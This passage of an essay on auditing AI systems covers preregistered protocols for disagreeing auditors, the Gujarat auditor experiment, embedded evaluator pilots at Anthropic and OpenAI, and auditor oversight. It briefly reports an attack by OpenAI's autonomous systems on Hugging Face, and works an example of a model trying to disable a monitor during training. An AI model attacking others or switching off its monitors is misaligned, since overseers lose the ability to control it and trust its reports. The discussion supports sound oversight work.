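Two auditors could agree on a bad method, preregister it, blind the data and still get a worthless answer that neither can easily reject. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* acknowledges that preregistration doesn't guarantee that a measure captures what it should. The Psychonomic Society's *Preregistration of a forking path* asks whether a preregistered finding deserves more weight than an identical one that wasn't preregistered. Preregistration adds little if every reasonable analysis gives the same result. It matters more when the result depends on the method, but even then it only shows that the analysts didn't pick the method for its result.

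The best protection is to try the method on a case with a known answer. Before the real test, someone outside both teams could create applicant records in which women's selection rate is exactly 70% of men's. If the agreed method reports 85%, it is wrong, and the auditors will find out before either has anything to lose. This won't catch faults in how the real records were produced, such as the cutoff date that everyone missed in the COMPAS data, so someone also has to examine the raw records. The auditors should publish as much data and code as they can so that outsiders can look for problems.

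Tests can't settle disputes over values, such as which kind of error Broward County should have tried harder to avoid, but these disputes usually include factual questions, and it helps to separate them. Auditors can report the result under each standard and leave the choice of standard to whoever has the authority to make it. Ideally that person chooses before seeing the results, because it is easy to find reasons to reject a standard after learning that one's own product fails it.

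### A protocol for two auditors of a hiring tool

Suppose the employer from the earlier example has settled on a cutoff of 70. Auditor A sends the tool 2,000 pairs of applications that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. The tool scores both versions alike, so A reports no bias. Auditor B examines real applicants, finds that women's selection rate is again 0.72 times men's, and reports bias. They exchange data, and each reproduces the other's figures. They disagree about why the women who apply do worse. B thinks the tool marks people down for career breaks, which more women have taken. A thinks the men who applied had more relevant experience.

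Before doing any more testing, they sign a document that covers:

1. **Agreed facts.** Both sets of figures are correct.
2. **The system.** The seller freezes the current version. The cutoff is 70, incomplete applications count as rejections, and every application from a repeat applicant counts.
3. **The deciding test.** The tool scores the next 6,000 applications from women and the next 6,000 from men twice, once as submitted and once with dates adjusted to remove career breaks without changing anyone's total experience.
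4. **The predictions.** With the breaks removed, B expects a ratio of at least 0.80, and A expects no more than 0.75.
5. **The rule.** If the 95% confidence interval overlaps only one auditor's predicted range, that prediction stands. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. (The audit protocol in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) also has an "inconclusive" verdict, so that auditors don't have to turn weak evidence into a pass or a fail.)
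6. **The concessions.** The auditor whose prediction fails will withdraw that explanation in writing.
7. **The standards.** A uses "bias" to mean treating identical applications differently. B uses it to mean selecting women at less than 80% of men's rate for reasons unrelated to the job. Neither has to accept the other's definition.

A third team runs the test. Each auditor nominates three candidate teams with no ties to the seller or to either auditor, then strikes out two of the other auditor's candidates. An arbiter whom both auditors accept chooses between the two remaining teams, holds the data and rules on procedural disputes.

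The arbiter first gives the team a practice set of past applicants whose recorded sex has been shuffled. The team writes its code on this set, and both auditors check it. Fifty AI analysts also follow the written plan on the practice set, which would cost about $84 at the earlier price. If the analysts' ratios differ, the auditors clarify the plan. The team then runs the finished code on the new applications.

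Suppose the ratio for the applications as submitted is again 0.72. With career breaks removed, the tool selects 21.5% of women and 26% of men, a ratio of 0.83 (95% confidence interval about 0.78 to 0.88). The interval overlaps B's predicted range but not A's, so A withdraws the explanation based on experience.

The auditors may still disagree about the verdict. Auditor A can argue that the tool penalises men and women equally for a career break, and Auditor B can reply that a break has nothing to do with whether someone can do the job. Part of this disagreement is factual, and the auditors could design another test to examine that part if the employer has records of how well its hires performed.

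Whatever the result, the arbiter publishes one report by a date fixed in the original document. The report contains the plan, every departure from it, the results, and as much of the data as privacy allows. If the auditors still disagree, it also includes a joint statement of what they agree on and gives equal space to each auditor's verdict, the reasons for it, and the evidence that would change it. The employer can then see that the tool treats identical applications alike, that it selects women at 72% of men's rate, and that removing the penalty for career breaks would raise this to about 83%. The employer can ask the seller to remove the penalty without first deciding which auditor is using "bias" correctly.

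## Who selects, pays and oversees the auditors

A company that commissions an audit usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and controls what the auditor sees. This arrangement can distort published verdicts even if every auditor is honest. The hiring tool passed under four of the eight defensible specifications, so a seller who knows which auditors prefer the lower cutoff can get a pass by hiring one of them.

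### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on auditors' incentives took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions since 1996. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to test a different way of hiring the auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

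Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the formal rules looked strict. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the measurements alone would cost at most plants, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

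The researchers took 473 plants and randomly assigned half of them to a new system, which differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. A second team made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
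4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate, judged by the second team's.

The second team also visited some plants under the old system and found that auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from using more honest people.

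The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties if an auditor reported their pollution accurately.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The old system already had certification and compulsory rotation, so the experiment does show that those two had not been enough. The repeat visits were probably a strong deterrent. If each reading has a 20% chance of a recheck, the second team has a $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$ chance of rechecking at least one of ten invented readings.

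Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from finance, a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat system would be easiest to copy for routine audits, such as those of hiring tools in New York City. There are many employers and the audits are similar, so a public agency could assign auditors at random and pay them from a fund that employers finance. The system would be harder to copy for frontier models, because few organizations have the expertise to audit them.

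Repeat checks need more care. The second team in Gujarat measured the same pollutants in the same places, but a second AI auditor might use different prompts and a different grader. If the first auditor's pay depended on matching that checker's results, the auditor would try to guess the checker's preferences. A fair recheck would rerun the auditor's own prompts on the same version of the system, with the same settings and grader. The clinic could have a second team repeat 40 of its auditor's 200 prompts, which would expose invented results and many careless ones.

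This kind of check would not stop an auditor from making whichever defensible choices suit the client. An auditor who passed the hiring tool at a cutoff of 60 would get the same ratio every time. Random assignment would at least prevent the seller from picking that auditor, and a written rule setting the cutoff would remove the auditor's choice.

### Access and publication in late 2026

AI companies began offering auditors much deeper access in September 2026, after the field was alarmed by details of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like"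 access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise on 12 September.

Anthropic started with METR. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six employees have Anthropic equipment and space in its offices. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the agreement, adds that their access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in a few categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of its models' design. METR can comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified.

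Anthropic says it does not publish everything itself because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

In November, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, a broader right than the categories announced in October. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it said this could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

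OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The participants are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal activity. According to the announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

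Apollo Research and Transluce have published the most detail about their terms, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
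| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, with selected evaluations and transcripts |
| Company's power over the report | Redactions in set categories | Redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions of non-public information, and no results on internal-only models |

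Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI approves in advance which employees the assessors can talk to freely. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that assessors also couldn't read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation,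 that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He also said that OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision while the two sides were still talking. Since Chen said "initial", OpenAI may later widen access, and it is too early to know how the pilot will turn out. But OpenAI had announced that Apollo would assess training, safety tests and internal use, which Apollo could not do from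 one part of one model's training. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

### How unequal access can reverse a verdict

Suppose a developer trains a model in five stages, and in one of them the model tries to switch off a monitor. Auditor A can see the records of one stage, chosen at random, and Auditor B can see all five. Each has a 90% chance of noticing the attempt if the records show it. If $c$ is the share of the stages that an auditor can see and $d$ is the chance of noticing the attempt there, the chance of finding nothing is

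$$1 - cd.$$

This probability is $1 - 0.2 \times 0.9 = 82\%$ for A and 10% for B. If they work independently, they will reach opposite verdicts about 76% of the time, even though they are equally skilled and use the same method.

A finding of "no problem" from A is also much weaker evidence than the same finding from B. Suppose a regulator initially sees a 50% chance that the model made such an attempt somewhere, and that neither auditor raises false alarms. A clean report from A should lower this to $0.82/(0.82 + 1) \approx 45\%$, while one from B should lower it to $0.1/(0.1 + 1) \approx 9\%$. If both auditors report only "we found no attempts", the regulator can't tell how much reassurance to take from either report. A should instead report that it found no attempts in the one stage it examined, since that wouldn't conflict with B finding an attempt in another stage.

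Limits on publication can have a similar effect. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but can publish results only about released ones. If it found serious deception in the internal model and none in the others, it could publish only the good results. An auditor without this restriction could see the same evidence and publish the opposite verdict on OpenAI's models. Transluce can publicly state whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, which would warn readers but not tell them what it found.

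*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit. But an auditor who tests the model after the fix may pass it at about the time the first auditor's report failing it is published.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can support:

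| Level | What the auditor can examine or establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
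| AAL-3 | The company's systems, processes and risks, taking still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The scale would help readers compare opposite verdicts. If one auditor passes a developer at AAL-1 and another fails it at AAL-2, the second may have seen records that the developer didn't show the first. But a higher level doesn't settle disagreements about thresholds or interpretation. METR had extensive non-public data when it concluded that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

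A scale based on access also gives little information about the question each auditor asked. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests building assessments around specific safety claims that the developer makes and the evaluator tries to verify or disprove. "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use" is more useful to audit than "our models are safe", because both sides can work out in advance which records would test it.

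### Inspecting the auditors

Brundage and colleagues also recommend accrediting auditors and creating a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe a cooling-off period before moving between audit work and the industry. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor.

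One proposed model for overseeing AI auditors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB registers the auditors of companies listed in the United States, sets their standards and inspects a selection of their audits. It inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. It can fine auditors or bar them from auditing listed companies.

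PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These percentages don't apply to all audits, because the PCAOB chooses many of the audits it inspects for their risk. A company's accounts can also be correct even if its auditor gathered too little evidence, just as an AI auditor could pass a safe system on the basis of a test too weak to show that it was safe.

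Some evidence suggests that inspection improves audits. In 2016, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with others in countries that kept its inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and more often doubted that a client would survive. The countries also differed in other ways, so inspection may not explain the whole gap.

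When a listed American company changes its financial auditor, it must disclose any recent disagreements with the old one about accounting or the scope of the audit. The outgoing auditor must state in a letter whether the company's disclosure is correct. A similar rule for AI would let readers know if a developer had replaced an auditor who was about to fail its model.

The PCAOB didn't change who pays financial auditors. Company boards still hire them with company money. Duflo and colleagues note that Congress declined in 2002 to require companies to rotate audit firms regularly, even though three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported the requirement.

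### Evidence, second audits and appeals

Inspection depends on preserved evidence. American financial auditors have to keep their working papers for seven years. An AI auditor would need to keep the prompts, outputs, grades and code, while the developer kept the exact version of the model and the software around it. Storing a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes about two terabytes and costs around $40 a month at typical cloud prices. Keeping suitable hardware and software available to run it would cost more. The auditor doesn't need a copy of the model, because a digital fingerprint recorded during the first audit would show whether the developer later supplied the same files.

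With the evidence preserved, a company or a regulator could ask for a second audit, but a right to one could easily become a way to erase bad results. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of passing any single audit. If the seller can demand a second audit after failing, and the second result replaces the first, the chance of passing rises to $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$. With up to five attempts, it rises to 67%. The second result should therefore be reported alongside the first, so that anyone relying on the verdict sees both. Regulators, customers and people whom the system affects should also be able to ask for a second audit, because sellers will only challenge unfavourable verdicts.

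An appeal body could handle disagreements that the second audit doesn't resolve. Without having to repeat the measurements, it could check whether either auditor broke the standard or hid a conflict of interest, and order an adversarial collaboration if the auditors still disagreed about a fact. If they disagreed because the standard was vague, as with the clinic's rule on doses above the label, the body could clarify the standard for future audits. Applying the clarified rule to the seller who brought the appeal would be harder to justify, because nobody could have known the rule beforehand.

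### What the law requires

In most places, the law leaves AI companies to decide who selects, pays and oversees their auditors. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but the provision for using outside evaluators is in a voluntary code of practice. The code makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator. The European Commission can also evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act classes most hiring tools as high-risk but lets their sellers assess their own compliance.

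Some other high-risk systems need approval from an outside organization called a notified body. The Act does more to prevent conflicting verdicts on these systems. A developer must declare that it hasn't applied to another notified body for the same approval, and notified bodies must tell one another about refusals. Developers can also appeal decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of the largest online platforms. It bans fees that depend on the result, but the platform chooses and pays the auditor.

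California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. New York State's RAISE Act also relies mainly on disclosure. Illinois goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028. At the federal level, Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI presents its November pilots as part of keeping that pledge.

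New York City's law on hiring tools has no procedure for resolving conflicting audits. It requires employers to publish a summary of the most recent bias audit, so an employer who disliked the first auditor's figures could commission another audit and publish the new figures instead. The law also sets no pass mark, so two auditors can both comply while one describes the tool as fair and the other as biased.

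The EU's rules for notified bodies come closest to dealing with conflicts between auditors, mostly by allowing only one verdict at a time. This gives the developer a clear answer, but nobody learns whether a second competent examiner would have disagreed.

### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what auditors see and publish. Details of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help competitors do the same, and a faster race might be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. When two auditors disagree, a third with the same clearance could read both full reports and publish only the reason for the disagreement, which might reveal little confidential information.

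Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is less willing to rely on private judgment. Cotra argues that auditors can't simply certify that a company is safe, because the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature to have settled methods. Outsiders can't help develop better methods if they can't see the evidence. This is a strong argument against withholding experimental results, but a weaker one against withholding details of a model's design.

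Every auditor with deep access is another target for attackers. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that let them use public AI models at its expense. METR (2026) disclosed that in May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information but treated both as near misses. Working on the developer's premises, as Transluce is doing, reduces this risk but makes the auditor more dependent on the company for equipment and computing. A developer that supplies only a small computing budget can make a model look less capable without editing the auditor's report.

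Cost is a bigger problem for small companies. A clinic can't pay for two full audits of every chatbot it considers. It could ask for a recheck of a random sample, and commission a second full audit only for results close to the limit or systems that could do serious harm. Under the Gujarat arrangement, repeating a fifth of the measurements would add about a fifth to the cost of measuring, plus the cost of the extra visits. Central payment can also spread the cost across an industry, so a company doesn't pay more because its auditor was thorough.

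### Capture and shared mistakes

An auditor that refuses fees can still depend on the companies it evaluates. METR acknowledges on its home page that AI companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses for research as well as evaluations. An evaluator that needs access to unreleased models could lose it by annoying the companies that own them. The companies participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

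In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to the way regulators place examiners inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

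METR has nevertheless published unwelcome findings. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that claim (METR, 2026). This is good evidence that METR can disagree with Anthropic and keep its access. It doesn't show what would happen after a finding that threatened a major product launch, and it can't rule out subtler effects, such as METR giving the company the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is ambiguous. Gujarat's plants could not dismiss the auditors assigned to them. A law could give AI evaluators similar protection by guaranteeing access for a fixed term, whatever they publish.

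Stricter oversight could also lead auditors to make the same mistakes. If a standards body prescribes one test, the auditors it accredits will tend to agree, but they will all miss whatever the test doesn't detect. The analysts of the COMPAS data agreed on inflated reoffending rates because they all used the same faulty file. If an official standard had required that file, an auditor who rebuilt the sample from the original records might have failed an inspection for departing from the standard.

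Given Cotra's concern that audit methods are immature, a standards body could first require auditors to disclose who paid them, keep their evidence and state exactly what they examined, without prescribing a test. Where regulators need a common test to compare systems, they could reserve a small share of audits, perhaps one in ten, for teams that choose their own methods. Those teams' findings would sometimes contradict the common test's results, and the standards body would have to investigate which was wrong.
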